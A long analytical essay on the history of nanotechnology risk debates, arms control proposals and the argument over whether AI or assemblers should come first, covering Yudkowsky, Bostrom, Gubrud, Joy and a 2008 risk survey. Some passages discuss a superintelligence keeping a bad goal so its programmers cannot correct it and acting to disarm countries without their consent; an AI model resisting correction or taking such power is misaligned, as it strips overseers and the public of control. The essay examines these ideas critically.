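Slow early machines could resolve this difficulty. If the first replicators took weeks to copy themselves, other countries could build their own before anyone had fast ones, and the race between equals would follow. But if fast machines came soon after the first slow ones, Drexler's leading force would be more likely. Neither man estimated the time between the two. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* also treats the time needed to reach exponential production as a major variable in judging the risks.

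### Trade, secrecy and smaller powers

Thomas McCarthy's essay "Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System", online by March 2000, argued that countries able to make everything for themselves would depend less on one another and find it harder to judge one another's strength. If many of them could do worldwide damage, the great powers could no longer police the rest. McCarthy also argued that small groups could support themselves, so existing countries might break up.

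McCarthy also expected attackers to target people instead of factories and weapons. This makes some sense, because bombing a factory achieves little if its owner can replace it within hours. Gubrud, however, thought killing people would be pointless against an enemy whose machines ran the war. McCarthy's point applies better to an earlier stage, when a country could replace its machines quickly but still needed people to design and command them.

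When readers discussed the essay on a mailing list about the world economy, the Institute for Global Futures Research objected that McCarthy repeatedly wrote what nanotechnology "will" do without overwhelming evidence, and noted that much of his reasoning depended on nanotechnology bringing enormous wealth. The criticism is fair, and it applies to most of this literature. If assemblers could make only a few expensive products, countries would keep trading and arsenals would still be costly.

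The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology reached conclusions similar to McCarthy's. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argued that trade and the threat of mutual nuclear destruction had prevented a third world war. He thought nanotechnology would weaken both. A nuclear programme needs large facilities that other countries can watch, but a country with nanofactories could develop weapons quickly, test them cheaply and produce a huge stockpile overnight, so its neighbours could not know how strong it would be the following week. He acknowledged that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but thought it could also tempt them to strike first.

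Treder's argument about the threat to secrecy and warning is stronger than his argument that losing trade would make war more likely. Trade has been a weak protection against war. Britain and Germany fought in 1914 despite being important trading partners. Losing trade would remove one reason for peace, though probably not the main one. Treder was more persuasive about the disruption that would follow a collapse in trade. China was receiving more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment, and he feared violence there if foreigners stopped buying Chinese goods.

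*Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (Treder, 2006) compares two kinds of war. If both sides had molecular manufacturing, the war might last a relatively long time and kill billions of people. If only one side had it, the war might end very quickly and leave the winner in command of the world.

The center's aims conflicted. Treder said responsible nanotechnology meant first preventing an arms race, and second preventing any country, bloc or company from gaining a monopoly. But a monopoly is one of the surest ways to prevent an arms race, and Drexler's leading force would have relied on one. The center proposed some form of international administration instead, which would itself need enough power to stop a determined government.

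### Proposals for arms control

Drexler argued that ordinary arms control could not cope with nanotechnology. To check that nobody was cheating, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which would require as much trust as developing the technology together.

Gubrud accepted that inspectors could not enforce a ban on all military use of assemblers, but he thought a more limited agreement could work. In his view, the worst danger came from the sheer mass of weapons. Countries could promise not to build weapons on that scale or the facilities to produce them, and could let treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory to check that they kept the promise. He wanted countries to do this before any crisis, because a frightened government would be likely to withdraw from a weak agreement.

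Energy use makes his proposal more practical, because satellites could detect the heat that production gives off. In the example above, a country at full production would use 500 gigawatts, all of which would end up as heat. But it would reach that level three hours after starting with a single tonne of machines. Monitors would see the build-up but have almost no time to respond, unless the treaty also limited the number of replicators a country could keep. Early systems would be easier to inspect, because their special facilities would be harder to hide and slower to expand.

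Gubrud's most immediate proposal was a worldwide treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons aimed at objects in space. This would keep rival forces out of one of the places where he thought a first strike would be most tempting. He also wanted countries to settle their claims to the sea and space before those places became valuable, and to complete nuclear disarmament, although he had argued that nuclear weapons might help keep the peace. He believed that only a shared international security system could ultimately prevent war.

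Others agreed that governments should act early. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) called for an "Inner Space Treaty", a name that echoes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Foresight Institute's *National security implications of long-term nanotechnology* quotes Thomas Vandermolen of the US Navy, who compared doing nothing to giving every country a nuclear reactor and assuming none would use it to make bombs.

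The German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who also wrote with Gubrud, studied nearer-term military technology. *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann, 2006) considers what could appear within ten to twenty years, including tiny sensors, lighter weapons, autonomous vehicles of many sizes and implants in soldiers' bodies. Altmann asked whether each application would undermine existing treaties or the laws of war, or make an arms race more likely. He favoured preventive arms control, in which countries agree on limits before anyone deploys a weapon. His proposals included a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than a few centimetres.

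A size limit gives negotiators the clear line that Drexler thought was missing, though it is hard to enforce against objects designed to escape notice. It also avoids having to set how many weapons each country may have. History News Network's *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) quotes Altmann's view that nearly unlimited production of cheap arms would contradict the idea of limiting their numbers. Cold War treaties counted missiles and bombers that took years to build, but a count would be of little use if a country could double its arsenal during an inspection.

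## The argument over which technology should come first

In the late 1990s, some people who feared nanotechnic weapons expected them within ten or fifteen years, and no government was negotiating a treaty on them. These people began to argue about whether nanotechnology or AI should arrive first. Yudkowsky wanted to rush AI so that it came first. Bostrom also wanted AI first but put more weight on care. Gubrud suspected that early assemblers would be safer than late ones, and the computer scientist Bill Joy wanted people to stop working on both technologies.

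### Yudkowsky's race

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky said what he would count as winning and losing. Humanity would win if it created at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophes. It would lose if anything wiped out all intelligent life in the Solar System, and he counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial loss. His argument for racing went roughly like this:

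1. If nobody intervenes, nanotechnology will come first and its weapons will destroy the world.
2. Shields, treaties and the threat of retaliation will not prevent this.
3. A superhuman mind could prevent it.
4. AI is the only route to such a mind that people can speed up enough, because it is easy to invest in and uploading is much further away.
5. Almost any superhuman mind is better than none, so people should take whichever kind they can get soonest.

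Yudkowsky took much of the case for the first two steps from other people. In January 1999 he told the Extropians' list that Gubrud's paper was the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. Yudkowsky argued that countries could develop nanotechnic weapons with less warning than nuclear ones, strike first with them more effectively and gain more by using them. "So the world will blow up," he concluded. Gubrud had concluded from the same dangers that countries needed arms control and a shared security system. Yudkowsky also admitted in the *Plan* that he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos and could not find any account of the stages nanotechnology would go through. His case gives good reason to worry, but it falls well short of the near certainty his first step needs.

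In June 1999, Yudkowsky answered a request for fresh ideas about the future with *Interesting Pieces of the Future* (1999), which describes one future where nanotechnology comes first and another where AI does. In the first, the staff of Zyvex realize that their nearly finished assembler has enormous military value, about two months before the US government does and six months before any other government. The result is the "Horizon War", which probably turns the planet's crust into replicators. In the second, volunteers write an AI that learns to redesign itself better than they can. Less than a day later, it has worked out nanotechnology and is rebuilding the planet.

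Both futures contain assemblers, and if AI comes first, they arrive almost as soon as it does. So the race was about who would control the first assemblers, and Yudkowsky preferred an AI to any government.

To get AI built before nanotechnology, Yudkowsky wanted it to grow as fast as the early Web. Volunteers would write the core program and give it away, and companies would improve it because it made their own software cheaper to write. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 in reserve to keep the project going for three years. After he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he dropped the plan to rely on volunteers and companies in favour of a private team.

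In the fifth and most unusual step, he wrote about the kind of Singularity people got, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." He asked whether someone who believes that uploaded humans would be kinder than AIs should sabotage AI research to help uploading. He said no, because the fight would delay both projects and make nanowar more likely. This is a good argument against sabotage, but it gives AI programmers no reason to be relaxed about what kind of mind they build, since they can work on that without harming anyone else's project.

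### The arithmetic of the race

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation". In the simplest version, a planner scores each action by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. He illustrated the idea with two actions but did not assign values to the outcomes.

| | Nanowar | Singularity | Anything else |
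|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth 0 and anything else is worth v. The totals are then

Action 1: 0.50 + 0.20v

Action 2: 0.45 + 0.35v

Action 2 is better if v is more than one third. It lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten, which is a good trade unless the remaining futures have almost no value.

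Yudkowsky's other beliefs suggest a value for v. He thought ordinary human life was unstable and would end when people either blew themselves up or invented better minds. If so, "anything else" only postpones the outcome, and v is the chance that the Singularity still comes later. If the same odds apply after each postponement, action 1 eventually leads to the Singularity 62.5 percent of the time (50 out of 80) and action 2, the cautious one, 69 percent of the time (45 out of 65). But if the later chance is only 30 percent, his March 1999 estimate of humanity's overall prospects, the totals are nearly equal, at 56 percent for action 1 and 55.5 percent for action 2.

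Yudkowsky's rule was that navigation is the wrong method for making a decision if small changes in the assumptions change the advice. He said he never did the arithmetic and relied on rough comparisons. The race argument depends on comparing acting now with acting later. A high risk of nanowar justifies hurrying only if waiting makes the odds worse. He believed it would, because he expected assemblers to arrive in the meantime.

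Giving every Singularity a value of 1 also assumes that each one turns out well. Yudkowsky had called it a coin flip whether superintelligent beings would treat humanity well, and at those odds a Singularity is worth only 0.5. The cautious action is then better whenever v exceeds one sixth. If extra time makes the eventual AI safer, v rises and the case for caution gets stronger still.

### Plans in case nanotechnology won

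Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might already have too much of a head start over AI, so he also planned for it to arrive first. His first priority was to get some people off the Earth. A "survival station", probably in space, would have to support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a viable society. It would have to be ready before military nanotechnology was, and be somewhere out of the line of fire. He wanted the project to put the survival of the species ahead of that of individuals, including himself, because if any intelligent life remained, someone would eventually write an AI. As a first step, he suggested funding a paper on what such a station would require.

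Timing was this plan's main weakness. Yudkowsky expected people to design the stations in advance and launch them once nanotechnology was available, but he also expected its first uses to be "entirely destructive". The builders would have only the time between the first assembler and the first weapon, and on his own view there might be no time between them. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud had already called escape into space a fantasy. He argued that a war over the Earth would follow the settlers, and might target them first, because seizing territory in space would be a provocation.

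The other plans were:

- **An AI for nanocomputers.** This was the brute-force program described earlier, which Yudkowsky considered the single most effective preparation.
- **Enhanced brains.** If that program failed, nanomachines might make someone intelligent enough to write a better one.
- **People who are hard to corrupt.** Volunteers would watch their own brain activity on a scanner and try to learn what it looks like when they are making excuses for themselves. A desperate government might hand power to a group with a reputation for this kind of honesty, though he called the chance "a fringe probability".
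- **Friends in the laboratories.** He wanted Zyvex to know who the AI researchers were, so that they would have access to assemblers from the beginning.
- **An archive.** The prospect of nanotechnology might start a nuclear war that set civilization back ten to fifty years. Records of AI research, stored in a place such as Australia, might help AI to win the next race.

Yudkowsky had already debated the effects of a nuclear war with Billy Brown on the Extropians' list. Brown had argued that even a full nuclear war would only return industry to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades. He thought that huge numbers of people would die, but that the survivors would still reach a Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that they would have better odds the second time. He guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that frightened survivors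 would oppose intelligence enhancement more strongly than weapons. Neither man had much evidence about what the survivors would do, but an archive is cheap and would be useful if either was right.

### Bostrom's ranking and his case for AI first

In 2002 Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, gave the AI-first argument its first academic form. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Among the ways this could happen suddenly, he ranked the causes roughly by how likely each was to bring about extinction. The list begins:

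1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology;
2. nuclear war;
3. the end of a computer simulation, if people are living in one;
4. a badly programmed superintelligence;
5. a genetically engineered disease;
6. gray goo released by accident;
7. something nobody has foreseen;
8. a disaster caused by a physics experiment.

He put nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator looked much easier to build than a defence against it, and would need no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find. Even with a good defence against terrorists, countries might fight the kind of war Gubrud described. He put superintelligence fourth because its programmers might give it the wrong goal. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, for example, it might turn the Solar System into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

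Bostrom offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion. It is only a partial guide to his view of AI because it covers only sudden extinction. A superintelligence that kept people alive but locked them into a narrow and disappointing future would belong to another of his categories. He put the total chance of an existential disaster at 25 percent or more but did not divide it among the causes.

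His main proposal was "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial value, because a ban on free-living replicators would fail if even one group broke it. But governments and funders could affect how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps which came first. He thought they should speed up vaccines and sensors, slow down biological weapons, and try to have defences in place before many countries could build replicators.

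Superintelligence was a special case because it was dangerous but might reduce many other dangers. It could advise governments and, by speeding up all of nanotechnology, shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and a working defence. But nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom argued more simply in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that people may avoid the risks of nanotechnology if superintelligence comes first, but must survive both if nanotechnology comes first.

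Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys civilization if it arrives first, and a the chance that superintelligence does. The chances of surviving are then

AI first: 1 − a

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − a)

Developing nanotechnology first carries a higher total risk than developing AI first whenever the risk from nanotechnology is above zero, however dangerous AI is. This makes the argument strong, because people who disagree completely about AI's danger can still agree about the order. But it works only if the risk from AI is the same in either order and a successful AI eliminates all of the risk from nanotechnology.

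Bostrom himself mentioned one exception. If it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading people instead of programming an AI, nanotechnology might need to come first, because it would make uploading much easier.

He also had a plan in case the technologies arrived in the wrong order. In his scenario, a leading laboratory builds an assembler when most of the research behind it is public, designs for dangerous replicators are already on the Internet, and nobody has a defence. He argued that responsible countries should then restrict how people use assemblers until a defence is ready, press every other country to join them, and attack any that refuse. He thought that developing assemblers without controls in this situation would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He suggested that the attackers might afterwards compensate the people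 of the attacked country.

Whatever its moral merits, the plan could start the war it was meant to prevent, because the coalition would be threatening to attack a country that might have nuclear weapons. The coalition would also have to judge correctly how close that country was to building assemblers, even though satellite images might show little evidence of them.

### Gubrud on early and late assemblers

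Gubrud briefly suggested the opposite in his 1997 paper. He wrote that if assemblers came early, people might have a better chance to get used to factories that copy themselves and understand their implications. If assemblers came late, the time between the breakthrough and full-scale use would probably be too short for anyone to control events, since by then computers would be faster and AI might be ready to do the design work.

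Bostrom and Gubrud agreed that AI would speed up nanotechnology. Bostrom saw this as a benefit because it would shorten the dangerous period, but Gubrud saw it as a danger because governments would have less time to respond.

Both could be right. Suppose that, without AI, people would need ten years after the first dangerous replicators to build a defence, and that the risk of a fatal attack is 5 percent a year. The total risk is then about 40 percent. If AI makes the work ten times faster, the defence takes one year and the risk falls to 5 percent. But if the same AI also lets ten times as many groups build replicators, the risk in that year rises back to about 40 percent.

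The answer therefore depends on who has the AI. Bostrom imagined one superintelligence that would use its head start to protect everyone. Gubrud imagined machines about as capable as people, owned and directed by rival countries. If AI spends a long time at Gubrud's stage before reaching Bostrom's, people would face the danger before they had a superintelligence to protect them. Bostrom thought the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. Gubrud's concern would matter little in that case, but a great deal if the transition took ten years.

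### Joy's proposal to give up all three technologies

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written software that helped build the Internet. He had no interest in choosing which technology should come first. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described how a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 had persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive within his lifetime. Physicists had earlier led him to think that nanotechnology might never work, but in 1999 one of them told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical, and he came to expect assemblers within about twenty years.

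Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could copy themselves, so one replicator could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Building them would also require knowledge more than rare materials or large facilities. He feared that this would give "extreme individuals" a power that only governments had possessed before.

He rejected the alternatives. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the same problems with them. A shield against replicators could attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. The remaining choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

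Joy's precedent for giving up a dangerous technology was biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally, reasoning that they were hard to invent but easy for others to copy. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that it would be harder to verify that people had given up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because these were mainly commercial and had no clear line between civilian and military uses. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets, an oath for scientists and engineers, and whistle-blowers willing to risk their careers.

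The precedent supports only part of Joy's case. Giving up biological weapons made sense for the United States even if other countries cheated, because it could rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. Joy's plan would have needed much better inspections, and the technologies it covered were also worth a great deal of money.

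### Replies to Joy

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because it came from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller. He said a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only the most dangerous products, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, as the Foresight Guidelines already proposed.

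He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that the harm they do is less than a tenth of a percent of the benefit of computers and networks, and he expected people to defend themselves much more vigorously against something deadly. But that estimate averages over thousands of small attacks. Programmers have improved their defences by studying viruses that got through, and no one could do that after a replicator had destroyed the biosphere.

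Max More, the philosopher who had co-founded the Extropian movement, replied less politely in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of a worldwide agreement at "practically zero" and thought a partial one would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people. He argued that less responsible people would ignore even Kurzweil's narrow limits, so open societies should develop all these technologies faster and build defences as they went, including ways of limiting runaway AI. More also objected on moral grounds that ageing and disease kill people every day, and that anyone who blocks a possible cure shares the blame for those deaths.

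Freitas and Merkle opposed a ban for the same reason in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who thought a British law of 1875 banning private experiments with explosives and rockets was why German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because the missiles came almost seventy years after the law, from a large German military programme. The law covered only private work, so the British government was free to start its own programme.

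These replies are most convincing for a technology that a small group could already build. In 2000 nobody could build an assembler with any amount of money. Gubrud expected a serious attempt to cost billions of dollars, and thought it foolish to expect a small team to succeed in the near future. An underground laboratory could hardly have gained a monopoly on something that the richest countries did not know how to make. An agreement among a dozen of those countries might therefore have delayed assemblers for a long time, even if some groups evaded it. Joy's proposal would have worked best well before a breakthrough, when few people saw any need for it.

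The replies also depend on careful researchers producing more defence than offence. But most participants in the argument, including Bostrom and Joy, thought that attacking would be easier than defending. A careful researcher who publishes each step towards the assembler also brings attackers closer to it. If attacking is easier, the fear of disarming careful researchers justifies funding defences, but it doesn't justify More's call to speed up everything.

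Joy later came somewhat closer to his critics' view. Freitas and Merkle quote him as writing in late 2003 that, since these technologies would not stop themselves, people should try to "give the good guys a head start". This is close to Bostrom's position, although it leaves open who the good guys are and which technology they should work on first.

### Whether anyone could choose the order

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought that nobody could stop nanotechnology but that people could speed up AI. These beliefs are compatible because a government can stop a technology only if everyone who could build it cooperates, whereas anyone with money and talent can speed up their own project.

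Yudkowsky hoped to bring AI forward by at least ten years, starting with about $100,000. He also endorsed what he called Clemmensen's Law, which holds that modest changes to society will not move the date of the Singularity by much. He used it to argue against getting distracted by politics, but he gave little reason to think that a small software project would have a larger effect.

AI did get far ahead of assemblers. Companies built it to make money, not to beat nanotechnology, and they used chips that other companies had improved for the same reason. Assemblers attracted far less money. This suggests that very large investments can affect which technology comes first, but it doesn't support the idea that a small institute could do so with its own research.

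The two technologies are also too closely connected for anyone to speed up only one. Software far short of superintelligence can still help chemists design molecules. If ten years of progress in AI bring assemblers five years closer, a project that advances AI by ten years gains only five years on nanotechnology.

### The cost of hurrying

Bostrom's inequality assumed that AI would be equally dangerous in either order. Now suppose that rushing raises the risk from a to h. Rushing is still the better choice if

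h < 1 − (1 − n)(1 − a)

where n is the chance that nanotechnology destroys civilization while people take their time. If a carefully built AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the limits are as follows.

| Risk from nanotechnology while waiting | Highest AI risk at which rushing still pays |
|---|---|
| 45% | 56% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 24% |

By Yudkowsky's estimates, racing to build AI first made sense. He gave AI even odds of treating people well, and his statements of March 1999 imply a chance of about 45 percent that some other catastrophe would come before superintelligence. A hurried AI with a 50 percent risk is just inside the first limit, but it would be far outside if the nanotechnology risk were 20 percent. The argument therefore depended heavily on his belief that nanotechnic weapons were both near and almost impossible to survive. Assemblers still did not exist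 in 2026, so any extra risk people took with AI in those years to beat them would have gained nothing.

In 1999, Yudkowsky did not think haste would add much risk. When Brown asked for assurance that the AI would be sane even if a truck hit its author, Yudkowsky answered that sanity was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things". He believed he had already written down most of the important precautions on a web page, and that other people could probably build a sane AI by following it.

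He was more worried about interference. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the AI is almost ready to run when the institute's directors lose their nerve or insist on adding rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wanted whoever understood the AI best to decide how to program it, and proposed contracts that would let the engineers take the code and leave if the directors interfered too much. He thought someone who understood the AI well would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

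Yudkowsky was right that frightened directors could make a design worse, but the arrangement would also have protected engineers who were wrong. An expert can make a fatal mistake without doing anything blatantly suicidal, and the people with the most invested in running the program would have made the final decision about whether it was safe. Yudkowsky later abandoned his relaxed view of the problem.

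Bostrom took the danger more seriously from the start. In 2003 he described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He argued that an AI with a friendly top goal would keep it, because changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved. The same reasoning implies that an AI with a bad goal would keep it too, so its programmers might not be able to correct it.

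He advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but did not say what to do when care and speed conflict. A single team with no rivals could take all the time it needed, but teams competing to be first will be tempted to take less care. The inequality gives a partial answer, since the time worth spending depends on how fast the danger from nanotechnology is growing, but nobody in the debate had a reliable estimate of that.

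### What a friendly AI would have to do

The case for AI first also assumes that a friendly superintelligence would end the danger from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky made this part of his definition of winning, which required a mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophes. Bostrom gave reasons for the assumption, some stronger than others.

Advising governments is the weakest of the ways a superintelligence could reduce the risk from nanotechnology. Countries in an arms race often know they would all be safer with a treaty, but fail to agree on one because they do not trust each other. A superintelligence could invent better methods of inspection, but governments would still have to accept them.

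Faster progress on defences would be more useful, but somebody would have to install them all over the world, including in countries that might see this as an invasion. The superintelligence would need either the consent of every important government or the power to act without it. Bostrom thought it might well have that power. He expected it to quickly develop several technologies, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear country safely.

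An AI with that much power could prevent a war fought with nanotechnology, but nobody could overrule it if it made a mistake. Its builders might also program it to serve only themselves, which Bostrom listed as one of the main ways the project could go wrong. For everyone else, a takeover by such a group might be little better than one by the first country with assemblers.

The protection would be even weaker if several countries had superintelligences at about the same time. Even one that was perfectly loyal to its owners might build weapons for them, and it would not necessarily be friendly to other countries. Gubrud argued that fully automated industries and armies could start an unstable arms race even without assemblers.

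Bostrom claimed that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, but it would probably make superintelligence more dangerous. Nanocomputers would give small groups enormous computing power, so many more people could try to build an AI and fewer of them would be careful. This is a better argument for developing AI first than any Bostrom gave, though it assumes that nanocomputers would arrive before anyone had learned to make AI safe. On the other hand, a world that had lived through the arrival of assemblers might already have set up the inspections and international security system that Gubrud wanted, and could have used them to control AI as well.

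## How AI came to rank above nanotechnology as a risk

In 2002 Bostrom ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Twenty years later, people who worked on threats to human survival worried far more about AI than about nanotechnology, and few of them discussed assemblers except as something an AI might build. Yudkowsky was among the first to change his mind, and he described in detail how it happened.

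### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his past mistakes. He had grown up believing that new technology was nearly always good and that people who warned about it were nearly always wrong. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he dates his first doubt to 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts were arguing that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. Some talked about unbreakable diamond walls. He answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every bit. By the end of the debate he had realized for the first time that intelligent life might not survive.

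He already intended to build AI as fast as possible, and after this discovery he decided to carry on, "but now, with a different reason". The race against nanotechnology was thus an argument he found for what he was already doing, not a conclusion he reached by comparing strategies. That may be why he never did the arithmetic.

Yudkowsky was willing to accept any kind of superintelligence because he believed that it would discover real moral values if they existed, and that if none existed, a world without people would be no worse than a world with them. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalls treating every step towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". That is hard to reconcile with his 1999 statement that how superintelligent beings would treat humanity was a coin flip, but he probably meant that a superintelligence that got rid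 of humanity would have a good reason.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described how to design an AI with benevolent goals, and how its psychology would differ from a person's. He later said he had thought of this work as a contingency plan in case there were no moral truths for the AI to find. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He came to think he had admitted his mistake too gradually. Each time his confidence fell a little, he repaired the argument for the old plan instead of looking for a new one.

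He abandoned the plan in late 2002. By then he thought of a superintelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever goals it has. Very few possible goals would leave anything that people value, and more intelligence would make the AI better at achieving a bad goal without correcting it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he concludes that his 1997 proposals, so far as they were coherent, would have been fatal. He decided to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI.

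He had changed his opinion of AI but not of nanotechnology. He writes that even after he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he "still believed the Singularity was invulnerable", a belief he later gave up. In 2008 he still thought molecular machines were so powerful that a hostile AI would want to build them within a week.

The earlier inequality for the risk of hurrying shows that this change was enough to reverse his strategy. A hurried AI with even odds of causing a catastrophe had just satisfied the inequality. If a hurried AI's risk is instead 95 percent, and a careful AI's is still 20 percent, rushing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only when the risk from nanotechnology is above about 94 percent.

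Yudkowsky still felt that time was short, but his rivals were now other AI projects instead of weapons laboratories. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, which he thought would need at least $100 million a year, but that nobody was paying for it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". Faster computers would let less careful people build an AI.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised this problem in reply to the 2008 post. He thought that making an AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. This is a sound reason not to join the race, but it doesn't solve Legg's problem, because careful researchers would still have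 to live with whatever the winner builds.

### The 2008 survey

Other people who studied these risks still rated the two technologies as roughly equal risks. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire that asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

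| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

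The participants thought nanotechnology weapons and AI were the two most likely causes of extinction and gave them equal odds, but they thought the weapons more likely to kill a million or a billion people. The median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that many participants expected an AI able to kill a billion people to kill everyone. They thought nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to cause extinction. So by 2008 these participants had largely accepted Phoenix and Drexler's view that deliberate use was more worrying than escaped gray goo.

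The survey is weak evidence about the risks themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom warn readers to take it "with a grain of salt", and they do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some participants left a blank to mean zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to take catastrophes seriously. Treder and Phoenix gave a talk there on molecular manufacturing, so some participants may have just heard a vivid warning about it.

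The median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is higher than the median for extinction by all wars, even though most writers feared that those weapons would be used in war. Participants probably did not check that their answers were consistent, though terrorist use of the weapons could also explain the difference.

Each figure also combines a guess about whether the technology will arrive with a guess about how deadly it would be. Someone who gave nanotechnology weapons 5 percent might have thought assemblers were certain to arrive but rarely fatal, or unlikely to arrive but usually fatal. The years since 2008 without an assembler should lower the first person's estimate very little, since that person may still expect one well before 2100, and the second person's somewhat more. The survey cannot show how many participants held each view.

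### The 2008 book

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic put AI in the part on unintended consequences, with climate change and physics experiments, and molecular manufacturing in the part on hostile acts, with nuclear war and terrorism. They wrote that neither technology posed much risk yet, because neither existed, but that both might eventually threaten human survival. Nuclear war and biotechnology seemed more urgent to them.

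*Global Catastrophic Risks* gave AI a special position, calling superintelligence "arguably" the main challenge to humanity's future and adding that a friendly one could remove many of the other risks. The book made no such claim for molecular manufacturing, although its chapter on the technology was alarming. Phoenix and Treder argued there that molecular manufacturing could give many governments, companies and even individuals the power to destroy all unprotected people, and that at least one of them might well be insane. They wanted as few groups as possible to have the technology until somebody found a defence.

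The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote the foreword, took neither danger as seriously as the editors did. He mentioned nanotechnology only as a source of economic progress and thought people should keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to superintelligent machines. A year later, Bostrom (2009) still listed the two together among the gravest risks of the century.

### Assessments from 2014 to 2025

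The charitable funder Open Philanthropy later looked into the subject under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". Open Philanthropy (2014) published notes of a conversation with Phoenix, who thought that existing nanotechnology was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that the danger lay in factories able to copy themselves. If each factory copied itself once a day, one could become a billion in a month. The funder's 2015 review reported little agreement about whether, how or when anyone could develop the technology.

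The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds research on such threats, included AI and nanotechnology in a list of twelve. The press report *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* quotes its concern that atomically precise manufacturing could make it easy to build large arsenals. The report also describes a wider public debate about AI. There was no comparable debate about nanotechnology by then.

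In 2018 Umbrello and Baum asked whether assemblers would do more good than harm. They weighed the likely effects on wealth, the environment, war, surveillance, AI and space travel without quantifying them, and expected the largest effects to be on the environment, war and AI. They tentatively suggested that the net effect would be positive, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might solve climate change. Clemmensen and others had hoped in the 1990s that assemblers would hasten AI, but Umbrello and Baum counted this effect as a harm.

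Their sum treats each effect separately, an important gap that they acknowledge. It leaves out, for example, the possibility that a war fought with assemblers would undo the environmental gains.

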